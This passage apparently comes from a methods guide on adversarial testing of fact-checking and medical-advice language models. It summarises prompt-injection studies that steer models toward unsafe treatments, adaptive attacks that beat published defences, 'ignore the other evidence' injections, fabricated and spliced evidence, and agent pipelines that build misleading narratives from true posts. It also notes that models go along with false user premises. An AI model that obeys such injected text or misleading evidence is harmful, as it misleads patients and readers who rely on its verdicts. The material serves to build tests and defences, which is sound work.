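Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three small commercial models. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient asks for treatment, and ran each three times per model with an injection and three times without. The injection altered the patient's message at the third of six turns. It counted as successful if the model recommended the unsafe or unsuitable treatment at the fourth turn. The models did so in 102 of 108 injected dialogues and 4 of 108 controls.

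All six failed attempts were against Claude 3 Haiku, which refused every time to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. A follow-up used the same scenario with a refined attack, which succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts against GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the 15 controls produced the unsafe advice.

The trial mixed the two senses of injection. In seven scenarios the added text steered the model using details about the patient, and in the other five it included fabricated studies or guidelines. The results by scenario imply that 60 of 63 attempts succeeded with patient details and 42 of 45 with fabricated evidence. These rates can't be fairly compared, because each scenario received only one strategy and the researchers reserved fabricated evidence for the most dangerous treatments. The article's discussion attributes all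 102 successes to fabricated evidence, including the 60 that used patient details.

The controls became more informative later in the conversation. At the sixth turn, half of the injected opioid dialogues still contained the bad recommendation, but so did 10 of the 36 opioid controls. The injection therefore accounted for about 22 percentage points, not 50.

The main result is too large to be due to chance, but it applies narrowly. The 108 dialogues are repeated runs of 12 scenarios, so they amount to far fewer than 108 independent tests. The attacker could also rewrite the patient's own messages, for example through a malicious browser extension. That gives the attacker much more control than planting a sentence in a document the system might retrieve, so we can infer little from the 94% success rate about injected evidence in a verification test.

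### Fixed items and attackers who adapt

Research since 2025 has consistently found that tests with fixed injections underestimate what a determined attacker can do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce forbidden content. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

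*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a similar result for a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and attacks developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back from development. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate on a selection of five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

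Newer models resist many familiar attacks, which makes fixed test sets less informative. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, which left little room to measure whether any defence helped. Some recent models also resist stronger attackers. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the model resists unfamiliar attackers.

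A tester can still make a fixed set more demanding by choosing items that have fooled robust models, as long as those models are not among the systems being compared. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest with more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, all of which failed at least once. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

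The resulting score should be reported with the date of the items and a statement that the attacker could not adapt. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, follows this practice. It also describes an adaptive attack, but the attacking program never received a useful signal to learn from. The paper limits its claims to fixed injections and doesn't count the failed attack as evidence of robustness.

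## Name obfuscation

Name obfuscation replaces a name in either the claim or the evidence, but not both, so that they call the same thing by different names. Usually the name in the claim is replaced. The targets are the names of people, places and organisations, and technical names such as those of drugs and species. This mismatch can make a verifier fail even when the claim is true, clearly worded and free of planted text.

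### Six operations, from mild to severe

Suppose the evidence in the bridge example includes one more entry:

> **Passage C:** The county register lists the Tarrow Bridge as County Bridge 14. Local people call it the Heron Span.

| Operation | Claim after the edit | What identifies the referent | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official alias | Ilse Varnholt designed County Bridge 14, which opened in 1932. | Passage C | Supported |
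| Abbreviation | I. Varnholt designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1932. | Passage A; the evidence mentions only one Varnholt | Supported |
| Variant spelling | Ilse Warnholt designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1932. | Passage A; no other name is close | Supported |
| Rare synonym | Ilse Varnholt designed the Heron Span, which opened in 1932. | Passage C | Supported |
| Description by role | The chief engineer of the County Roads Board designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1932. | Passage A | Supported |
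| Generic placeholder | Person X designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1932. | Nothing | Not enough information |

The order roughly reflects how much work a reader has to do, which may not match what is difficult for a system. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) describes tests on 500 clinical scenarios with three kinds of alteration: untidy notes, missing details, and ambiguous abbreviations of drug and condition names. The abbreviations reduced every method's performance the most. Abbreviations often have several meanings; in the bridge example, "T. B." could be Tomas Brandt or the Tarrow Bridge.

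A tester also needs a way to tell a new name from a new spelling. *ColdDDI* (2026), a benchmark for predicting drug interactions, divides the number of two-letter sequences that two names share by the number that occur in either, and accepts a synonym only if the result is below 0.6. "Varnholt" and "Warnholt" share six of eight sequences, which gives 0.75, so they count as spellings of one name.

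### When the label stays the same

The label stays the same if a careful reader can still tell from the permitted sources alone who or what the claim is about. Otherwise it becomes "not enough information". The tester therefore has to specify which sources are permitted. Without Passage C, the evidence would not show what "County Bridge 14" refers to, and the item would test whether the system could already resolve the alias.

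The reader must also be able to rule out other candidates. "The bridge over the River Tarrow" could mean either of two structures, because Passage B puts the Lunden Viaduct ten kilometres upstream.

A placeholder should still refer to a particular person, as "Person X" does, even though the evidence doesn't identify that person. Replacing a name with "an engineer" changes what the claim says, because the phrase could refer to any engineer. The false claim "Tomas Brandt designed the Tarrow Bridge" would become "An engineer designed the Tarrow Bridge", which is true.

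Items whose referent can't be identified shouldn't count towards the name obfuscation share, because this attack type is supposed to preserve the label. They are still useful as a control, since a system that labels the Person X claim "supported" is probably ignoring the name and matching the rest of the sentence.

Source items originally labelled "not enough information" pose a similar problem. A system that fails to recognise an alias will probably give that answer, which would be correct for these items. It makes sense to report them separately or leave them out.

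A list of genuine aliases is only a starting point, because an alias can be wrong in context. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, built a test called RABBITS by replacing generic drug names with brand names in medical exam questions. When physicians on the team reviewed the first automatic swaps, they found skin treatments in place of intravenous drugs, combinations in place of single drugs, and names of veterinary products. The team had already removed brand names such as "today" and "perform", which a program would have confused with ordinary words.

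### Search failures and linking failures

An unfamiliar name can cause two kinds of error, and better search would fix only the first. In a *search failure*, the system looks for "Heron Span" and never finds Passage A. In a *linking failure*, it has the right passages but doesn't identify the Heron Span and the Tarrow Bridge as the same structure.

To separate search failures from linking failures, the tester reruns the failed items with the correct evidence supplied. Suppose a system using its own search answers 230 of 250 source items correctly, then gets 40 of those 230 wrong when the names are obfuscated. If it answers 28 of the 40 correctly when given the right passages, those 28 are search failures. The other 12 are linking failures, though search may also have failed on some of them.

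The supplied evidence must include the passage that explains the alias, or the rerun will test prior knowledge. It should also contain as many passages as the original search returned. Supplying only the relevant ones would also remove distractions, so errors caused by distraction would be counted as search failures.

*ColdDDI* describes a similar experiment, in which a small language model predicted whether two drugs interact, before and after both names were replaced with synonyms. Across 556 pairs of drugs, the model gave the same answer 73.0% of the time when the prompt contained only the names, and 84.6% when it also contained facts about each drug, such as the enzymes that process it. Each condition used a separately trained version of the model, so the added facts may not explain the whole difference. But the results suggest that evidence helps a good deal without removing the problem,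 since about 15% of answers still changed.

A tester who can't rerun the items can check which evidence the system cited. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) report both label accuracy and a stricter score that also requires the right evidence in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*. On nine paraphrased claims, eight systems averaged 43% on labels and zero on the stricter score. Guessing among the three possible labels would get about a third right, so label accuracy alone would have greatly overstated the systems' performance.

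### Name attacks on fact-checkers

*FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg* (Kim and Allan, 2019) describes two early attacks of this kind, both entered in the FEVER 2.0 contest. For one of them, EntityLinking, Kim and Allan looked for Wikipedia sentences that give two names for something fairly obscure, then wrote a claim using the name that the main evidence doesn't use. One claim was "Kanha Tiger Reserve has a significant population of swamp deer". The reserve's article mentions the barasingha, and another sentence gives "swamp deer" as another name for it, so the claim can be labelled "supported" without any outside knowledge.

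Their other attack, EntityLess, used claims without a helpful name to search for, such as "No university has more than 5 alumni who became U.S. presidents". The claim is false because Harvard has eight, but the system has to identify Harvard without being given the name. Liu and colleagues describe this attack as replacing specific names with generic terms. But this example is a claim about all universities, not a disguised reference to one, so it tests search more than name obfuscation.

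Neither the EntityLinking attack nor the EntityLess attack has a usable score. Kim and Allan report that systems got both label and evidence right on only about 20% of their claims, but just 9 of the 203 claims were EntityLinking and 10 were EntityLess. Annotators checked five of each and accepted five of the ten, rejecting three for wrong labels and two for bad grammar. Five accepted claims were too few for the organisers' breakdown by attack. The swamp deer item is still a good model for building name obfuscation items.

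In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked newer systems that use language models and search the web. Their program, built on GPT-4o, rewrote each claim, tried it on a stand-in fact-checker and revised it for up to ten rounds. Two of its ten strategies disguise names. One replaces a name with a description or role, and the other replaces it with a chain of clues, such as "the engineer who taught the designer of the Lunden Viaduct". A system would need Passage B to work out that this is Varnholt, and Passage A to check the claim about her.

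The test used 1,642 claims, about half of them true, and left out those labelled "not enough information". The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Fact-checker | Original claims | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5 | 61.9 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 51.1 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 53.7 |

LEMMA and DEFAME scored close to the level of guessing, about 50%, so their scores could hardly have fallen further. With misspellings and lookalike characters, however, DEFAME stayed above 70%.

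It isn't clear how much of this damage came from disguised names, because Ou and colleagues give no results by strategy and didn't rerun the claims with the correct evidence. The stand-in fact-checker scored 90.5% on the original claims partly because it often found published fact-checks containing the same claim and its verdict. Disguised names may have contributed to the damage by making those articles harder to find.

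Their experiment also shows why the label rule matters. When they switched off the program's meaning check during rewriting, the verdict changed for 43.3% of claims, but only 23.1% counted as valid attacks. With the check on, the figures were 42.1% and 36.6%. The automatic part of the final standard was fairly loose and required only moderate similarity to the original and no contradiction. "An engineer designed the Tarrow Bridge" doesn't contradict the original claim, so the human review that Ou and colleagues added for borderline cases was essential.

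### Knowing an alias and using it

Drug names are good for testing because experts have already catalogued which names are equivalent. RABBITS uses 525 pairs of generic and brand names and 726 questions from two exam datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA. Replacing generic names with brand names lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average, and Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.7%.

The larger models could match more than 97% of the swapped pairs when asked directly, but they didn't reliably use those matches while answering another question. Failure to recognize the aliases therefore explains little of their drop in performance. Testing whether a verifier can match aliases can't replace testing it on altered claims.

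The ordinary Llama 3 8B lost 7 points, while two versions with extra medical training, which had scored much higher on the original questions, lost 14 and 15. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that such models may be overfitted, meaning that they have learned the particular exam questions too closely.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap between what models know and what they use. They asked five models to write messages that treated a drug's two names as different drugs, much like asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini complied in all 50 cases, although all five models could match the names almost perfectly. When the prompt allowed refusal and reminded the models to recall the facts first, GPT-4o and GPT-4 refused for the right reason in 47 of 50 cases. The requests contained a false assumption, so part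 of the failure was the models' tendency to go along with the user. A verifier that reads claims written by strangers could have the same weakness.

Not every follow-up found an effect. In *Reliability of large language model knowledge across brand and generic cancer drug names* (2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues asked three GPT models about interactions between cancer drugs and found no significant difference between brand and generic names. But accuracy was below 26% on four-option questions, about what guessing would achieve, so the result provides no evidence that the models are robust to name changes.

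### What else changes with the name

A new name can differ from the old one in familiarity, language, length and the clues it contains, and any of these differences could lower accuracy even if the system links the names perfectly.

Familiarity is probably the most important factor. Gallifant and colleagues counted drug names in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. The exam questions may be familiar too. The researchers found overlapping text in Dolma for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of those from MedMCQA, and suggest that this is why the swaps lowered scores less on MedQA. They also note that the swaps did not lower the MedQA score of OLMo, a model trained only on Dolma. However, OLMo scored only 31% on MedQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so its score had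 little room to fall.

Some names also reveal the answer. Generic drug names often have endings that indicate the type of drug, such as "-olol", so a model can infer the type without knowing the drug. *What's in a Name?* (2026) describes models that used these endings to classify invented drugs. In Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), the language model Olmo 3 showed little specific knowledge of 51–59% of the drugs tested and seemed to depend on such word parts for another 12–18%. Replacing a generic name with a brand name may therefore remove a clue as well as require the model to link the two names. Similarly, "Heron Span" is less recognizable as the name of a bridge than "Tarrow Bridge".

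In *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022) tested three programs that find names in text and sort them into types, which is similar to what a fact-checker must do if it builds its search queries from names. They replaced the names with unrelated ones, so the programs had to recognise new names but not link them to the old ones. They scored each program out of 100, based on both the share of names it found and the share of its finds that were right.

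| Replacement | Score for that type of name before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| People: US names | 93–94 | 88–92 |
| People: Indian names, both sexes | 93–94 | 90–91 |
| People: Thai women's names | 93–94 | 81–84 |
| People: the word "Dodo" | 93–94 | 83–93 |
| Places: Irish place names | 95–96 | 68–73 |

Indian names did about as little harm as American ones, so the harm from Thai names may not be due simply to their being foreign. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suspect memorisation, particularly for places, where 76% of the words in the original test names also appeared in the training data, compared with 61% for people. The Irish result may also be partly artificial, because the software added a generated suffix for each additional word in a longer place name, and some of the generated names were probably not real places.

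A good control for familiarity, language and lost clues is to use the new name in both the claim and all the evidence. If both call the bridge "the Heron Span", the system doesn't have to link two names. Any remaining loss in performance comes from the name itself, and any extra loss when only the claim uses the new name comes from the mismatch. This works only when the tester supplies the evidence, because the tester can't change the name on web pages.

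Length needs a different control, because replacing "Ilse Varnholt" with "The chief engineer of the County Roads Board" lengthens the claim from 10 words to 16. The tester can compare the 16-word claim with "Ilse Varnholt, the chief engineer of the County Roads Board, designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1932", which has 18 words and the same description but keeps the name. If the system gets the 18-word claim right and the 16-word claim wrong, the extra length is unlikely to be the cause.

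## Spliced evidence

A tester splices evidence by joining sentences from different passages so that the combined text misleads. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) mentions "evidence collages", a similar technique in which people mixed verified and unverified material by hand to influence journalists, authorities and the public.

Researchers have tested several kinds of altered evidence that look much alike. The results differ greatly depending on whether the evidence contains forged sentences or only genuine ones.

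### Four forms and their labels

These examples use Passages A and B. Unless the table gives another claim, the claim is still that Ilse Varnholt designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1932.

| Form | Altered evidence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence mixed in | "The Tarrow Bridge carries the coast road across the River Tarrow. Ilse Varnholt, chief engineer of the County Roads Board, designed it, and it opened in 1932. The town library moved in 1951." | Supported |
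| Fragments about two similar things joined | "The Tarrow Bridge carries the coast road across the River Tarrow. Tomas Brandt, a former pupil of Varnholt, designed it, and it opened in 1951." | Supported, if the input also includes Passage A and shows where each sentence came from |
| True sentences that imply something false | Claim: "Tomas Brandt succeeded Ilse Varnholt as chief engineer of the County Roads Board." Evidence: "Ilse Varnholt, chief engineer of the County Roads Board, designed the Tarrow Bridge, and it opened in 1932. Tomas Brandt, a former pupil of Varnholt, designed the Lunden Viaduct, and it opened in 1951." | Not enough information |
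| Real passage with an edited fact | "The Tarrow Bridge carries the coast road across the River Tarrow. Ilse Varnholt, chief engineer of the County Roads Board, designed it, and it opened in 1951." | Supported, if the input also includes the genuine Passage A and a reason to prefer it |

The edited passage is a fabrication, because the claim that the bridge opened in 1951 appears in no source. If the tester adds it alongside the genuine Passage A, it is a planted false claim and belongs with the injections. The other three are splices, since every sentence comes from a source, with only small repairs such as replacing "it" with a name. The splice that uses the library sentence adds a second date but implies nothing false, so it is most useful as a control.

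The joined passage is a borderline case because "it" now refers to something else, which makes the second sentence false. If the tester replaces "it" with "the Lunden Viaduct", the sentence is true again but describes the wrong structure.

### True sentences about the wrong thing

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured a very similar contrast. It used 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015, and the options always included "insufficient information". Each question came with a correct passage and two misleading ones. The *out-of-scope* passage was true but concerned a different date, place or entity, for example the wage in 2016. The false passage gave the 2016 figure as the figure for 2015, so both supported the same wrong answer.

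Six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions. The table covers only questions that a model got right without a passage.

| Passages supplied | Share of answers that switched to the wrong figure |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 29.3% |
| False only | 75.4% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | 0.9% |
| False and correct | 21.0% |

Repairing a single pronoun can therefore matter a great deal. A spliced passage resembles the false passage if "it" now refers to something else, and the out-of-scope passage if the text names the viaduct. Splices that name the viaduct may be too easy to be worth including when the input also contains the right evidence, but the models already knew these answers and might have done worse on obscure facts.

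Models also chose the false passage's answer more often when that passage came first (38.1% of the time) than when the correct passage came first (3.9%), so testers should vary the position of the splice.

When asked directly whether an out-of-scope passage applied to the question, models recognised that it didn't in only 62.4% of cases. Even in those cases, they chose the wrong figure 20.3% of the time when answering from that passage alone. Telling them to use only applicable passages roughly halved these errors, mainly because they chose "insufficient information" far more often, but it also lowered their accuracy when they had the correct passage.

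The out-of-scope passages in *MisleadQA* state the date, place or entity they describe. Genuine sentences seem to do more harm when nothing marks them as coming from elsewhere. In *ARBITRA*, the paper on identifying hackers' techniques in security reports, the cross-report test mixes in genuine sentences and the conflicting-statement test adds invented remarks.

The researchers measured precision, the share of the techniques listed by a system that were correct. Adding sentences from other reports lowered GPT-5.5's precision from 33.5% to 27.8%, and adding invented remarks lowered it to 26.6%. The precision of the researchers' own system fell from 72.2% to 65.7% and 66.2%, respectively. Misplaced genuine sentences lowered precision about as much as fabricated ones, although the small differences mean little with only 31 reports. The third test, a semantic perturbation that reworded telltale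 phrases, mostly made systems miss techniques. The researchers' own system's recall, the share of the correct techniques that it found, fell from 63.5% to 54.5%.

One component of that system had to quote an exact phrase from the report for every technique it listed. Its precision still fell from 60.5% to 50.2% in the cross-report test, probably because a sentence from the wrong report is just as easy to quote. Requiring a verifier to cite its evidence may therefore offer little protection against splicing.

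### Misleading narratives made of true statements

The claim that Brandt succeeded Varnholt is harder to guard against, because each sentence of the evidence remains true in its new place. Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to mislead *paltering*. *JANUS* (2026), a study of distortion in messages written by language models, draws on research into paltering and on earlier work showing that the selection of facts shapes how people interpret them.

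Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, give a formal definition for sets of evidence. Each fragment must satisfy a "local truth" condition, meaning that it is correct by itself. The set is a "global lie" if it makes a false explanation seem more probable to the reader than the true one:

*P*(false explanation | fragments) > *P*(true explanation | fragments)

Three language-model agents automate the attack. A Writer drafts a narrative from true material, an Editor cuts it into posts and arranges them, and a Director checks the posts against the records and requests revisions. None of the posts is supposed to state the false conclusion.

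In a later, larger study, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (November 2026), Hu, He and colleagues built such narratives around 1,090 rumours from six events discussed on Twitter. Fourteen models read the posts and then judged whether the posts supported the rumour. Twelve accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer near the start of an attack and later reported his death, and the model concluded that he was the first victim. In another, posts about a siege mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

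How the material is arranged seems to matter a good deal. For one event, the three agents achieved an acceptance rate of 77.0%, compared with 26.8% for a single agent with one prompt. A majority vote over five runs of the reading model didn't solve the problem, since groups of models still accepted about 60–75% of the rumours.

These rates probably overstate the models' errors somewhat, because some of the posts came close to stating the rumour. For example, one rumour was that a gunman had converted to Islam, and the posts included reports that mentioned a conversion. Accepting that rumour is a much smaller mistake than inventing an order of deaths. An automatic classifier found that 6.3% of a sample of 158 attacks contained at least one post that would establish the rumour by itself.

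A misleading narrative is also hard to identify from its effect on a model. Hu and colleagues found that removing the post that most increased a model's belief reversed 15.5% of verdicts, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But an influential post may be good evidence. In artificial worlds where they knew all the facts, narratives that did establish their conclusion produced similar patterns of influence.

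Their proposed monitor therefore raises an alarm if the posts together strongly favour a claim but no single post establishes it. In tests, it flagged 91.1% of the attacks and 4.4% of ordinary sequences of posts. Showing its assessment to four models improved their accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Its weakness is that sound conclusions often depend on several sources. When the researchers built narratives in the same way around claims that were not rumours, only 38.8% of the narratives contained a post that established the claim by itself.

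A test set should check for the same weakness. The claim "The designer of the Tarrow Bridge taught the designer of the Lunden Viaduct" is supported, but only by Passages A and B together. A system that refuses to combine passages would do well on the claim that Brandt succeeded Varnholt but get this one wrong. Without controls like this, a splice share full of "not enough information" items would reward a system for being unhelpful.

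### Building a splice

The tester starts by choosing two passages that are easy to confuse but give different answers. A good rule from *MisleadQA* is to change one of the details that determine the answer, such as the entity, date or place, and keep the others fixed. The second passage must not apply to the original question. For instance, a statement about wages "from 2014 to 2016" would not work for a question about 2015, because it covers that year.

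Next, the tester cuts the passages at sentence boundaries, because smaller cuts can make a true sentence false. For example, Passage B includes "Tomas Brandt, a former pupil of Varnholt, designed it". Removing the first six words leaves "Varnholt, designed it", so she appears to have designed the viaduct, despite the stray comma.

After joining the fragments, the tester repairs the pronouns and relative dates. If the library sentence were placed in the middle of Passage A instead of at the end, "designed it" would seem to refer to the library. "It opened the following year" depends on the date in the sentence before it. A repair should replace such words only with what they meant in the source. If the tester deliberately leaves a pronoun unrepaired so that its meaning changes, the tester should note this in the record, because these items are closer to fabrications and probably harder.

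A record of the joined passage might look like this:

| Fragment | Source | "It" in the source | "It" in the splice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Tarrow Bridge carries the coast road across the River Tarrow." | Passage A, sentence 1 | – | – |
| "Tomas Brandt, a former pupil of Varnholt, designed it, and it opened in 1951." | Passage B, sentence 2 | The Lunden Viaduct | The Tarrow Bridge |

Finally, a reviewer reads the claim with the full sources and confirms the label. The reviewer then reads exactly what the system will receive and decides whether a careful reader could still reach that label. Further label checks apply to all four attack types.

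### The contamination ratio

The difficulty of an item also depends on how much genuine evidence remains. The *contamination ratio* is the fraction of the supplied evidence that the attacker has altered or planted. The tester measures its effect by changing only this ratio while keeping the claim and label fixed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, did this with 638 claims about politics, health, history and other subjects. The name stands for GEO Poisoning Evaluation, where GEO (generative engine optimisation) means writing web content so that AI search tools will find and cite it. Each claim came with three documents, of which they replaced none, one, two or all three. They used four types of poisoned document:

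- fluent misleading passages written by a language model (FakeGPT);
- documents written to argue for the opposite verdict (PoisonedRAG);
- real documents with altered names, quantities, dates or causes (ATA, for Adaptive Tampering Attack);
- an instruction, presented as an official document, to ignore the other evidence and return a particular verdict (Ignore Injection).

They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, each with four verification methods. Accuracy with clean evidence averaged 50.8% across these eight combinations. This is fairly low partly because a system had to choose the exact label from six, including "mostly true" and "half true". The table gives the averages after poisoning, in percent.

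| Poison type | 1 of 3 replaced | 2 of 3 replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeGPT | 38.0 | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| PoisonedRAG | 32.3 | 28.3 | 12.2 |
| ATA | 28.2 | 20.6 | 9.2 |
| Ignore Injection | 41.5 | 32.6 | 14.6 |

None of these is strictly splicing, though ATA is the fourth form in the table of examples. ATA did the most damage on average at every ratio, and a single edited document lowered the score by more than 22 points. This may be because an edited document keeps the style and detail of the real one. If so, splices of real text could also be effective, but GPE didn't test them.

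The averages hide large differences between methods. With GPT-5.4, STEEL, which assesses evidence in several stages, was 42.8% accurate when all three documents contained injected instructions, but only 6.3% accurate when all three were edited. With the same model, the accuracy of RAFTS, which builds arguments for and against the claim, fell from 51.7% to 9.2% after one document was edited. Its score on a second measure, which gives partial credit for nearby labels, fell only from 82.5 to 61.4, so many of the new errors were labels close to the correct one rather than opposite to it.

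GPE replaced documents, so each poisoned document also removed a genuine one. Some attacks depend on this removal. Abdelnabi and Fritz's early taxonomy of attacks on evidence distinguishes *camouflaging*, which hides the relevant evidence, from *planting*, which introduces misleading evidence. In their experiments on FEVER, camouflaging worked only when the altered sentences replaced the originals, but planting worked almost as well when the originals remained. Adding rewritten sentences that agreed with the claim lowered a verifier's accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 38.4%, and adding just one lowered it to 44%. A tester should therefore record whether a splice replaces genuine evidence or is added to it.

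The ratio also means little unless the tester says what it is a fraction of. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, used a language model to write five misleading sentences for each of 11,677 claims, and released all 58,385. These made up 3.1% of the evidence collection for one dataset and 7.4% for the other. In the second dataset, they made up as much as 35.2% of the sentences that the search system retrieved, so the same attack could be described as either 7% or 35% contamination.

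In that case, the verifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative loss of 46.9%. The largest loss on the other dataset, which has three labels instead of six, was 15.2%. But the researchers contaminated only the training evidence and tested the verifier on clean evidence, so the results measure the harm from bad training data, not from altered test inputs.

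Most of the released sentences are fabrications, such as reports of audits that never took place. A few of the fifteen tactics are closer to splicing, such as presenting real facts in a way that supports a false claim. But a language model wrote these sentences too, without a record of source passages, so a tester would have to trace the facts before using them as splices.

### When the evidence supports the wrong answer

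A system that receives only the joined passage will sensibly answer "refuted", but the label carried over from the source item is "supported". Whether this is an error depends on how the task is defined.

If the task is to judge the claim from the supplied evidence, as in this design, the system is right and the label is wrong. If the task is to decide whether the claim is true, the original label is still correct, but the system can reach it only from memory or by guessing.

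In *MisleadQA*, a model that answered a question about 2015 with a figure explicitly given for 2016 made a clear mistake, whereas one that received only a false passage about 2015 and followed it did what a trusting reader would do. The 29.3% reported above is therefore better evidence of faulty reasoning than the 75.4%. Likewise, when GPE replaced all three documents, a system could usually get the right answer only by relying on what it had learned in training or by rejecting the evidence as suspicious.

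Even people may not be able to recognize false evidence. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write and refine false evidence for false claims. GPT-5's average belief in the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91 on a five-point scale. But domain experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, so it is hard to call the models unreasonable for believing it.

A good argument for keeping the original label anyway is that people who rely on a fact-checker want to know whether the claim is true, and a wrong verdict harms them even if it was reasonable. Abdelnabi and Fritz keep the original label. They study disinformation, so they don't require the attack to preserve the necessary facts. One of their methods paraphrases the evidence to omit the relevant fact, which lowered accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 51.0%. Across supported and refuted claims,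 83.8% of the changed answers became "not enough information", which is often the right answer when the evidence no longer shows whether the claim is true.

That is a sensible way to estimate the damage an attacker could do, but a poor test of verification. A system that ignored the evidence and answered from memory could score well, but it would fail whenever the evidence was new. The two kinds of item should have separate scores.

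A test from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) helps separate fair spliced items from unfair ones. The paper deals with claims taken out of their original text, and it treats missing context as a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict. For a splice, the tester can compare the label a careful reader would give from the supplied input with the label from the full sources. If the labels match, the item is fair. If they differ, the tester can add the missing source information or change the label to fit the input. An item that gets neither fix belongs in a separate set that measures exposure to bad evidence.

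Three labels are too few when passages conflict and nothing shows which is reliable, because "not enough information" would then cover both conflicting and missing evidence. The prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models as fact-checking judges, includes a "conflicting" verdict, which also covers claims that are literally true but omit important context. The study found that the models under-used such verdicts, so a tester who adds this label should also include unaltered items whose correct label is "conflicting".

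## Checking that the label is still correct

All four attack types can produce invalid items, meaning ones with a wrong label or unreadable text. In the earlier bridge claim, changing "designed" to "built" makes "not enough information" the correct label. If the tester keeps the label "supported", the test marks a correct answer as a failure and gives the point to a system that treats the two words as equivalent.

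### How invalid items bias the score

The *validity rate*, *v*, is the fraction of generated items that are valid. Let *a* be the fraction of valid items on which a system's answer matches the assigned label, and *b* the same fraction for invalid items. The measured score is then:

*S* = *va* + (1 − *v*)*b*

With *v* = 0.7, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, the score is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. The system gets 90% of the fair items right, but its reported accuracy is 69%. Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the bias:

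*S* − *a* = −(1 − *v*)(*a* − *b*)

Here the invalid items lower the score by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21 percentage points. They distort the failures even more, which matters to anyone reading those failures to find the system's weaknesses. Wrong answers to valid items make up 7% of the set and "wrong" answers to invalid items make up 24%, so about 77% of the apparent failures come from the tester's faulty items.

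The bias can also reverse a ranking. A worse system with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.7 scores 0.56 + 0.21 = 0.77, higher than the better system's 0.69.

The tester can't correct the score from *v* alone, because *b* is usually unknown. In the first example, the measured score is 69% and 70% of items are valid, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 56% (if *b* = 1) to 99% (if *b* = 0). The tester therefore has to find out which items are invalid.

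### Similarity scores

The easiest check uses a sentence encoder, a program that represents each text as a list of numbers, and rejects a rewrite if its numbers differ too much from the original's. But sentences that share most of their words usually get similar numbers, even if one changed word reverses the meaning, as when "opened in 1932" becomes "closed in 1932".

Chiang and Lee (2022) measured this on news reports in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* Replacing words with antonyms left the similarity about as high as replacing them with synonyms. It stayed above roughly 0.80 even when up to ten words were replaced with random common ones. Attack programs often use a threshold of 0.85 or lower.

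Comparing individual words works better for antonyms but not for words with several senses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the adjusted word embeddings that TextFooler uses scored 0.98 at telling synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 at telling synonyms for the right sense of a word from synonyms for a wrong one.

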